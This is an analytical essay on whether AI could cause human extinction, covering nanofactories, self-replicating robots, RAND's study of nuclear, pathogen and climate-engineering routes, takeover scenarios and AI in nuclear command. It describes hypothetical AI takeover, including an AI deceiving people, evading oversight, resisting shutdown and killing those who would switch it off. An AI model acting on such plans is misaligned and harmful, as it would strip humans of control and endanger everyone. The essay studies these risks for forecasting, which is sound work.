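An AI that wiped out humanity would lose the people who keep it running. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, crews keep power stations working, and chip factories depend on suppliers all over the world. Unless its goals did not depend on what happened afterwards, the AI would need a substitute workforce before it acted.

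Whether machines could replace human labour matters more for extinction than for disempowerment. An AI that had taken control but could not replace human workers would have a good reason to keep many people alive and working. Some routes to extinction, such as a war between automated armies, don't depend on replacing human labour, because nobody involved plans for the aftermath.

Nate Soares thinks an AI would want to do far more than keep its existing machines running. In a CNN story carried by Scripps News, he said that escaped AIs would not need to be malevolent to make the world unlivable for people. He said they would do so if more computers would help them reach their goals and they did not care about people. That would take an enormous amount of labour, which molecular machines or robots usually provide in stories about AI takeover.

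### Drexler's assemblers

The idea of molecular machines as a workforce comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would hold reactive molecules in the exact positions needed to bond as intended, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on random collisions. Assemblers could build almost anything, including more assemblers, and Drexler warned that replicating assemblers and thinking machines threatened life on Earth. He worked out the physics in his doctoral thesis at MIT, which became the book *Nanosystems* (1992).

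By 2003 he was describing a computer-controlled factory that would fit on a desk. Conveyors would carry molecular parts, and a series of larger and larger devices would join small parts into big ones. The factory could build another like itself, but it would contain no roaming nanobots.

Drexler expected such factories to be extremely productive because smaller parts can repeat their motions more often. Parts shrunk by a factor of a million can move a million times as often, which raises the factory's output per kilogram of machinery by the same factor. By that reckoning, a plant that took a year to make its own weight in goods would take about half a minute if its parts were shrunk that much. An AI with one such factory would soon no longer need human workers.

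### What Smalley disputed

Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He argued in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to control all the atoms in a reaction and too sticky to let go of them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler.

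Drexler replied that none of his designs had such fingers. Much like enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that make proteins in cells), he said, a machine only has to position whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours. Smalley then asked what kind of chemistry the machine would use. Enzymes work in water, he said, and living things cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would work dry. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different positions or molecules.

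Smalley's last letter has the better objection. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would make them react, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction. He suspected that the list of reactions that worked reliably this way would be "very, very short". A factory that copies itself would need many such reactions. The claim about water was weaker. Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had not found a scientist willing to endorse it, according to *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, from the Foresight Institute. Drexler co-founded the institute, so this is his side's account.

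The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a review for Congress, accepts that Drexler's arguments for molecular factories use established science, and sees no fundamental physical barrier to patterning materials atom by atom. But the committee found few experimental demonstrations of the key ideas, and thought nobody could reliably predict the factories' range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It also noted that a calculation can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

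The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which was achieved within a lifetime, and to present-day studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding experiments.

### Yudkowsky's bacteria

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses molecular machines to show how little an AI would need from people. In one of his scenarios, a superintelligence emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build better and better machines. In a later scenario, the machines are "diamondoid bacteria", which replicate using sunlight and the elements in air, spread around the world on the jet stream, get into people's blood and kill everyone at once. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

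The scenario combines machines that kill people with machines that repair data centres and make chips, and a forecaster should consider the two separately. A bacterium that can only copy itself and kill could not do the repair and manufacturing work. Yudkowsky's AI could do both because he assumes it has mastered molecular manufacturing in general. A later section deals with weapons that already exist.

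The blogger titotal is a computational physicist who simulates matter at the nanoscale. titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) traces attempts to turn Drexler's idea into a research programme. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s and aimed to sell working nanofactories by 2030. Its first task was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares working at that scale to a bricklayer having to glue a brick to his hand, glue it to the wall, and then rip his hand away.

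As far as titotal could tell, the collaboration published only theoretical work, and that work revealed problems. In one set of simulations, the better of two tools left its carbon behind only one time in five. Neighbouring tools would also stick to each other or tear hydrogen off each other, a serious difficulty for a factory that needs huge numbers of them. A later paper claimed that the tool worked every time, but titotal was sceptical.

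Only one experimental group joined, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. When the tip of a microscope breaks on silicon, the experimenter can repair it by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a piece of metal and back for each repair. The team switched to silicon. A theorist or a machine learning researcher could easily miss a problem like this.

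titotal guessed in 2023 that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 more years at the current rate of research, if it arrived at all. Enthusiasts' forecasts have certainly been poor. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected it no later than 2010.

### Experiments since then

titotal also called the research fairly dead. Private work was continuing, however, at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, where Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of two papers from 2026. Its parent company, Canadian Bank Note, bought a firm named Nanofactory Corporation in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*.

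In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon, one pair at a time. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface, but they reversed the arrangement. Tall molecules stand on the flat surface, each carrying a carbon pair, and the microscope lowers a flat silicon chip onto one of them. The carbon bonds to the chip at the chosen spot. When the chip pulls away, the molecule breaks and leaves the carbon on the chip.

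This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Three further steps placed a second pair beside the first and then lengthened each of them, with success rates from 84% to 97%. The largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms. The team also joined two pairs into a chain of four atoms in a form that nobody had reported before.

In the second, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon to strengthen the bond that had been breaking. The modified molecule pulled out silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in an L shape.

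All of this happened in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, so Smalley was wrong to think that controlled chemistry needs a liquid. The results also fit Drexler's reply that chemists can change the conditions until the right reaction happens. Smalley's list of possible reactions is still short, though. These tools can add carbon pairs and remove silicon or hydrogen atoms, on silicon rather than diamond, at 4 to 77 degrees above absolute zero. The papers are preprints by people who have worked for a company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues have not published their underlying data.

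The success rates are impressive for chemistry and much too low for a factory. If each step works 93% of the time and a single mistake ruins the product, nine steps in a row will all succeed about half the time:

0.93⁹ = 52%.

The chance of completing a hundred steps without an error is 0.07%, and a bacterium has roughly a hundred billion atoms. The National Research Council described the general problem of accumulating errors in 2006, adding that practical manufacturing systems overcome it by correcting errors. Blue and colleagues corrected one error by hand, removing a stray silicon atom that one of their steps had left on the surface. A self-copying machine would have to correct errors automatically, with many tools working side by side without sticking together.

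### Robots that build robots

Robots are a less exotic workforce, and companies are already trying to build them. Soares worries about Elon Musk's plans for robots that could make more robots. Soares told CNN that once robots can build power stations and robot factories, they are in some sense "a new mechanical life form". He thinks people could pass a point of no return without noticing. An AI that no longer needed people could then get rid of anyone who tried to switch it off.

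Robots were a long way from this in September 2026. According to the same story, Musk had repeatedly failed to bring his humanoid robot, Optimus, to consumers on schedule, let alone deploy millions of them or get them to build one another. One company's missed deadlines are weak evidence about what robots will be able to do in ten years. It would be much more useful to know how long a robot works before it breaks, how often a person has to step in, and how many of its parts come from plants with human staff. Companies have little reason to publish these figures, and sales videos don't show them.

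Thomas Larsen's group, the AI Futures Project, makes bolder assumptions in its scenario *AI 2027*. A modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and the scenario suggests that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might also double in less than a year, if it did not run out of raw materials. The comparison makes such fast growth look easier than it is, because it leaves out the plants that make the factory's steel, glass and electronics, which would also have to double.

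A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Say there are 100,000 general-purpose robots, each working 6,000 hours a year. Building another takes 3,000 hours of robot labour, including the mining, the parts and a share of the factory. Each robot can therefore build two more a year, and after *t* years there will be

N(*t*) = 100,000 × e²ᵗ

robots. Their number doubles every (ln 2) ÷ 2 = 0.35 years, or about four months, which is faster than the one-year doubling in *AI 2027*. Assume also that an AI would need ten million robots to keep its power stations, mines and chip plants going without people.

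| Further assumption | Years to reach ten million robots |
|---|---|
| None: robots never wear out and nothing runs short | 2.3 |
| Robots last two years on average | 3.1 |
| Robots never wear out, but chip plants can supply only a million robots a year | 10.3 |
| Robots last six months on average | Never |

All of these inputs are invented, and different ones would give different times, but the pattern is more reliable than the numbers. With the chip limit, the robots multiply quickly for about ten months and then increase by only a million a year, however fast they can assemble one another. With a six-month life, each robot builds just one replacement before it breaks, so the total never grows. A forecaster estimating how soon robots could replace people should therefore consider the supply of the scarcest part and the life of the least reliable joint before assembly speed.

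Robots could in principle build chip plants too, but those plants need machines that only a handful of companies can make, and each plant takes years to build and tune. Soares's point of no return, if it exists, comes when robots can do the last essential job that still needs people, which may be long after they have taken over most other jobs. People could in theory postpone it by keeping human staff in a few essential plants.

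Replacing human labour with nanotechnology or robots in a takeover would probably be harder than it sounds. Ten million robots would be very visible, but people would be building them deliberately, because robots are profitable. An AI willing to wait would not have to seize anything until its owners had built the workforce for it.

### Whether AI could speed up the research

The most important objection to the pessimistic forecasts is that they are about research done by humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to titotal's review, accepted that ordinary science would probably not produce Drexler's machines within our lifetimes. He asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He thought that if it took them ten years, they would probably have found a better way to take over by then.

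Kokotajlo and titotal both thought it at least about 95% likely that physics allows a self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium, in some material. They differed on diamond, which Kokotajlo thought was 80% likely to work in principle and titotal at most 10%. Their main disagreement was about timing. Kokotajlo guessed a 50% chance of a very powerful nanofactory of some kind, and only a 5% chance that it would use diamond. He admitted that he had made the number up, and said titotal was doing the same.

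titotal's case is that thinking is not the scarce input. Chemists can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for anything large, so they approximate, and a good simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Then somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but it cannot run a hundred thousand experiments in a minute.

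The 2026 experiments suggest that calculation can help researchers choose which experiments to try, but can't replace doing them. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strength of the two bonds that compete to break when the chip pulls away, and got 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts. The difference is too small to predict which would break, but in the laboratory the intended bond broke nearly every time. Theory was more useful when Blue and colleagues designed their second tool. They expected a stronger bond to favour removing silicon, and it did so more completely than they could have predicted. The experiments took careful work. In the first, the microscope lowered the chip 50 trillionths of a metre at a time and took a new image after every step.

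An AI could run many microscopes at once, and would not get tired or waste months on a bad idea. Kokotajlo thinks that superintelligences with a cooperative nation behind them could build an automated laboratory in a few years at most, and perhaps in less than one, with people doing the physical work. titotal thinks it would take more than a few years, and that some of those people would tell outsiders about it. This version of the takeover depends on human workers at the start, and whether they would stay loyal and keep quiet is a question for historians of secret weapons programmes and people who study intelligence services. Neither Kokotajlo nor titotal builds laboratories, so engineers who do could improve on both estimates.

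### What would change specialists' minds

Chemists are the best judges of which reactions are possible and how quickly mistakes add up. Many of them would take the Ottawa results more seriously if an outside laboratory repeated them, especially at room temperature. A molecular tool that built a working copy of itself would do far more to convince them. If chemists spent another decade adding atoms other than carbon and kept getting the wrong products, Smalley's short list would look right.

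Roboticists could say how close machines are to running a factory by themselves. They could look for a plant where robots do all the work for several months, including repairing one another, since maintenance is the work that most often still requires people. Economists could trace a robot's price back through its supply chain and estimate what share pays for human labour. Each time that share halved, robots would be noticeably closer to replacing human workers, even if the robots themselves looked the same.

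Machine learning researchers can help answer the question titotal and Kokotajlo disagree on most. They could test whether each generation of models gets better at predicting the outcome of experiments like those in Ottawa before anyone runs them. If the predictions became nearly always right, an AI would need far fewer experiments than titotal expects, though it would still have to wait for somebody to build the first factory.

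## Whether nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate engineering could kill everyone

Unlike molecular factories and self-copying robots, nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and gases that heat the planet already exist. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined whether an AI could use any of them to kill every human being. All three were researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that became known for its work on nuclear strategy. They thought it would be immensely hard, but they could not rule it out.

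### How the RAND study worked

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, a physical scientist, describes the project he carried out with his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to prove themselves wrong by working out in detail how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

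One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not show that the risk is small. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because a plan with a 5% chance of working would not be a conclusive threat, even though it would matter to most people.

The authors were not equally expert in all three subjects. The team list in RAND's assessment of global catastrophic risks (RAND, 2024) puts Lathrop under artificial intelligence, Moon under nuclear war, and other people under pandemics and climate change. Those other people may have advised on the later report, but they are not among its authors.

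The Sociable's *RAND Wargames To See If AI Could Wipe Out Humanity* quotes the report's conclusions on all three means. The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer explains that even an AI able to launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads could not target everyone directly. Fires in the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

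Vermeer and his coauthors could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. Vermeer goes further in the magazine, saying that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal and that an AI could help to spread them quickly around the world. The report's more cautious wording is the safer guide. In both accounts, the obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Vermeer and his coauthors also imagined humans, not an autonomous AI, overseeing and carrying out such an attack.

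Vermeer and his co-authors called only climate engineering a true extinction threat. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much stronger than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer. Vermeer says that releasing a smaller mass of them than the plastic people make each year would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

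An industry anywhere near that size would be hard to hide from inspectors, suppliers and neighbours. An AI could use a smaller one if it took twenty years, but atmospheric scientists would then have that long to notice the gas in their air samples. The authors admit that it is unclear what an AI would contribute to such a plan. Chemical engineers and atmospheric scientists could say more about its chances of success than AI researchers could.

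### Killing billions and killing everyone

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, which fits the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 people. Out of a population of 8.3 billion, that is about one in 1.7 million.

| Event | People left alive | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and famine that kill five billion | About 3 billion | Under 40% |
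| Disease that kills 90% of everyone | 830 million | 10% |
| Disease that kills 99.99% of everyone | 830,000 | 0.01% |
| Extinction, by the tournament's definition | Under 5,000 | Under 0.00006% |

Five billion deaths would be by far the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity, but 3.3 billion people would still be alive. Going from 8.3 billion people to 5,000 takes just over six tenfold reductions, and five billion deaths amount to less than half of one on a logarithmic scale.

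The last reductions would also be the hardest, because the survivors would not be a random sample of humanity. Many would be alive because they lived somewhere that the disaster had not reached. Suppose that 8.3 million people live in 1,000 isolated communities of 8,300 each, and that a disease kills everyone it reaches. If it reaches the rest of the world and 900 of those communities, 830,000 people survive. That is as many as would survive a disease that reached everyone and killed 99.99% of them, and making the disease deadlier could not lower the number. Even if it had a 99.9% chance of reaching each community, independently of the others, the chance that it would reach all of them would be only

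0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%.

These numbers are invented to illustrate which facts matter. A forecaster needs to know how many communities could feed themselves without outside contact, and for how long. Anthropologists, geographers and epidemiologists have evidence on that, but machine learning researchers normally don't.

The calculation also assumes that each community survives or dies independently of the others. A nuclear weapon has to be aimed at people and an ordinary epidemic needs someone to carry it to them, but a hotter atmosphere would affect every community at once. This helps explain why the RAND report treats climate engineering as such a serious threat.

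The paper points out that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild, because a small population with no functioning society would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. Ecologists and historians of collapsed societies know more about whether such a population would recover than virologists do.

### What specialists have published

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research on what could kill everyone, and its assessment of the literature on nuclear war agrees with RAND's. The greatest danger is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities and oilfields blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. Climate modellers disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to do this. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people,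 while Reisner and colleagues had predicted less soot and milder effects in 2019. Even the higher estimate leaves billions alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet seemed to disagree. Its members, dozens of experts from many fields, named 17 leading threats to health this century and said that only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI had "extinction potential". An accompanying editorial called the likelihood of both low. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission's warning that a nuclear famine would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. But worldwide famine also causes most of the five billion deaths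 that Xia and colleagues estimate, and concluding that it could cause extinction requires a further argument that even the last few thousand people would die. Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* notes that the commission was examining consequences and did not predict that either event would happen.

The commission included AI-designed biological weapons under malicious use of AI, so assessing that threat is largely a question of biology. Past epidemics have come nowhere near causing human extinction. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed perhaps 90% of the indigenous population, which is one of the six tenfold reductions. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

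The risk from engineered pathogens is harder to judge. In 2017, the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. Toby Ord put the chance at 1 in 30 over a century. ÓhÉigeartaigh suspects that extinction would most plausibly involve one or more pathogens together with something else.

Biologists have since identified a danger that the historical record does not cover and that no test of an AI model would have revealed. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. They thought such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If the bacteria could spread through the environment, they could reach an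 isolated village without an infected traveller, so distance would give much less protection.

Specialists also disagree about climate change. Ord and William MacAskill think the direct risk of extinction is very low, but Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the worst cases were "dangerously unexplored". That debate is about warming from ordinary human activity, so it neither confirms nor refutes RAND's claim about deliberately releasing stronger greenhouse gases.

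Combining disasters could still leave many survivors if each kills people at random. If a nuclear war left 3.3 billion people alive and a disease then killed 99.99% of them, 330,000 would remain. A combination gets much closer to extinction if the first disaster makes the second deadlier, or if an attacker aims the second at survivors of the first. In RAND's example of such targeting, nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres make up for a less lethal disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh still calls total extinction a very high bar for several threats together, and says the probability of such interactions is especially hard to estimate. A virologist and a nuclear strategist could each be right about their own weapon and still misjudge the combined risk.

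### What an AI would need

A RAND report lists four things an AI would need before it could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate engineering. Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, says an AI that lacked any one of them would fail. Machine learning researchers can test part of each.

| Requirement | What machine learning researchers can test | What other people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
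| The objective of causing extinction | Whether models pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and whether they hide them | Whether a person or group would deliberately give an AI this goal |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | How well models break into computer systems | Whether anyone can operate those systems through a network, and what staff would do about it |
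| The ability to keep going without human maintainers | How well models plan repairs and control robots | How long power stations, chip supplies and machinery would last |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | How persuasive and deceptive models are in experiments | Whether inspectors, police and intelligence services would notice |

The middle column contains evidence about how close AI is to having these abilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure progress on all of these from one model to the next, but they can't tell from the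 results whether the abilities would be enough to kill everyone.

The most disputable requirement is that an AI must want extinction. Hardly any humans have wanted human extinction. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve agents, hoped to spare its several thousand members. But an AI that was indifferent to people could wipe them out as a side effect of pursuing its own goals, as Nate Soares fears and ÓhÉigeartaigh also suggests.

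RAND argues that nobody could cause extinction through climate engineering by accident, because doing it on the necessary scale would require hiding the work from human observers. That is a good reason as long as the observers can intervene. If they couldn't, the AI would have no need to hide anything, and it could make the planet uninhabitable without aiming to cause extinction.

### If people lose control first

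The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction risks, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take control without killing everyone, then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. This is the post's main criticism. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people in a country of 9 million, or about 0.01%. A commenter defending the post adds that the AI would have billions of years to cause extinction.

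If this is right, RAND's obstacles matter much less. An AI in control would not need a weapon that works everywhere at once, since it could kill off isolated communities one at a time or leave people without land or food. The Observatory also asks why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND happened to choose.

One reader complained that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND deliberately studied techniques for killing everyone. The complaint is fair, but a forecaster estimating the total probability of extinction needs to consider both weapons and takeover. The Observatory's reply moves the question from weapons back to takeover without showing that extinction is likely. The Observatory also admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it.

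The Dutch surrender in 1940 is limited evidence that an AI could take over through a show of force, because the German army was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI would need robots or human collaborators to do the same, and it would need them everywhere. The German occupation also ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no such rivals, but gaining that control is the difficult part. Military historians and scholars of occupation could say how often a show of force has been enough and how often people have kept resisting.

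People might also lose control to AI without any use of force. Moon has since worked on that possibility with Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher who also contributed to RAND's 2024 assessment. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes people gradually leaving their decisions to AI because it is convenient, until AI has shaped all the options they choose from. There might be no clear moment when they lost control. This would be disempowerment, since nobody would have died by then. Whether extinction followed would depend on what the AI did next.

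The argument that an AI would have unlimited time supports some estimates much more than others. Geoffrey Irving's 50% has no time limit, so it would include an AI that took control and killed everyone a thousand years later. Evan Hubinger's 10% is for the next ten years. If an AI took control in the eighth year, it would have two years left to kill everyone. Governments could no longer stop it, but it would still have to reach the most remote communities quickly, so the evidence on dispersal and isolation would matter again.

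## How strategists and nuclear specialists judge the danger of AI-driven war

AI could lead to a nuclear war even if humans kept control of it. A president could believe a false warning, or attack a rival who seemed about to build a superintelligence. Strategists, who study how states threaten and fight one another, have mostly looked at AI as a risk of this kind. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave billions of people alive, but it would weaken humanity's defences against other threats, so an estimate that covers all the routes to extinction has to include it.

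RAND held three workshops in 2017 for nuclear specialists and AI researchers, with 15 to 19 people at each. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could severely damage nuclear stability, but disagreed about how, even within the same profession. Geist and Lohn say little about superintelligence, because they think it would either save or destroy humanity and so has limited relevance to nuclear planning. They focus on AI that is much better than the AI of 2018 but still makes mistakes. Their conclusions therefore have little bearing on the future Evan Hubinger fears.

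### False alarms and shorter decisions

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, which summarises an article by Erin Dumbacher in Foreign Affairs, credits the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, with preventing a possible counterattack by judging that the alarm was false. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves little time for such judgments. AI could give leaders more time by sorting the data faster, or less time if officers felt they had to keep up with it.

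The evidence for this danger is historical, and counts of past nuclear close calls differ. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) collects several lists. The Future of Life Institute counted 24 close calls between 1956 and 2016. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, counted three between 1945 and 2017 because he included only cases in which someone very seriously considered using nuclear weapons.

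Engineers can help by estimating how often a warning system fails, but that isn't enough to say what an alarm means. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, the system would always detect one, and it also raises a false alarm every ten years on average. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1) = 1%.

If AI cut false alarms to one a century, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to only 9%. In a year so tense that the chance of an attack was 10%, an alarm from the same system would be real 91% of the time. Strategists are better placed than engineers to estimate the yearly chance of an attack, because it requires a judgment about governments. An officer who knew only that the new system rarely failed might wrongly treat a 9% chance as near certainty.

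The United States already uses partly automated systems to detect and track possible missile launches. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how these systems process, check and present information. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. The Pentagon is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it is also adding AI to the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

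That agreement covers the decision to launch, but leaders could still act on bad information. Dumbacher worries about deepfakes that convince a leader an attack is coming and AI systems that invent facts or patterns. A faked video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms circulated widely within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. She wants humans to stay in charge of both early warning and the launch decision.

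Some states may still want automation. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, or Perimeter, so that it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American arms control officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ran a survey experiment on British members of parliament and the public, and argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If they are right, a government could have a rational reason to choose the more dangerous system, and reliability tests would not reveal that reason.

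### Finding the weapons meant for retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and let a country hit back. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive by being hard to find. If AI could find them by combining satellite images, sensor readings and intercepted messages, a country might think it could strike first and escape retaliation. Its enemy might then launch early for fear of losing its own weapons.

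At RAND's second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought AI could find an adversary's launchers. Another group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that generate realistic fakes, disagreed. They argued that most machine learning techniques are inherently vulnerable to manipulation, so a country could hide its launchers by fooling the system looking for them. The nuclear specialists may have been right about the sensors and missiles, but the AI expert knew about a weakness that could make them useless.

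Government officials and other policy specialists took up the same question at the third workshop. They suggested attacking the enemy's sensors and communications instead of its AI. They reached no consensus on the faking techniques. Geist and Lohn think this may be because most of them didn't know the technical details, the reverse of Herbert Lin's complaint that few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons.

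A calculation shows why both kinds of knowledge matter. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and its rival has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

A general who believed the figure was 99% when it was really 95% would think he had a 61% chance of escaping retaliation when he had only an 8% chance. The outcomes for each launcher are also unlikely to be independent in practice, because a decoy that fooled the system once could fool it fifty times. In the extreme case, a system with a 95% chance against each launcher would have a 95% chance of destroying all 50 and a 5% chance of missing them all. The attacker would then escape retaliation far more often than the table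 suggests, but a failure would leave the enemy's whole force intact. Machine learning researchers could test how often one trick defeats the whole search, but predicting whether a general would take the gamble requires knowledge of how generals make decisions.

Geist and Lohn argue that what each side believes AI can do matters at least as much as what it can actually do. A tracking system could cause a crisis merely by seeming to work, and one that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that does. Their main example is a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone, which Russian television revealed in 2015. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The drone would carry a huge warhead to the American coast, partly under its own guidance. Geist and Lohn see it as a response to Russian fears that American missiles and defences could leave Russia unable to retaliate.

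But many nuclear specialists seem unconvinced that finding submarines would change much. Williams and colleagues asked their respondents how they would change their estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe if the missile submarines of China, Russia or the United States became much easier to detect by 2030. The median respondent would not have changed it. Those who would have changed it disagreed about whether the risk would go up or down.

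### Attacking a rival's AI project

A state that thought a rival was about to build a superintelligence might attack before it was finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that this threat could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States can already threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks, and a state that expected sabotage would have a reason not to race for superintelligence. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not calling for attacks. They think that, if handled carefully, this situation could discourage dangerous projects without leading to war.

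The comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence has weaknesses, even by the strategists' own concepts. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to act before the harm occurred, based on its estimate of how far a secret project had progressed. Geist and Lohn define strategic stability as a situation in which rivals have no significant incentive to provoke each other, but a state that believes it will soon lose for good has a very strong incentive to do so.

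The best precedent for successful sabotage is probably the Stuxnet attack on Iran, which most observers attribute to the United States and Israel. It did not lead to a major war, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than a race but could lead to military escalation. If companies protected their AI projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Better security makes it harder for criminals or spies to steal a dangerous model, but it could also make sabotage less useful than bombing. The paper also doubts that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently.

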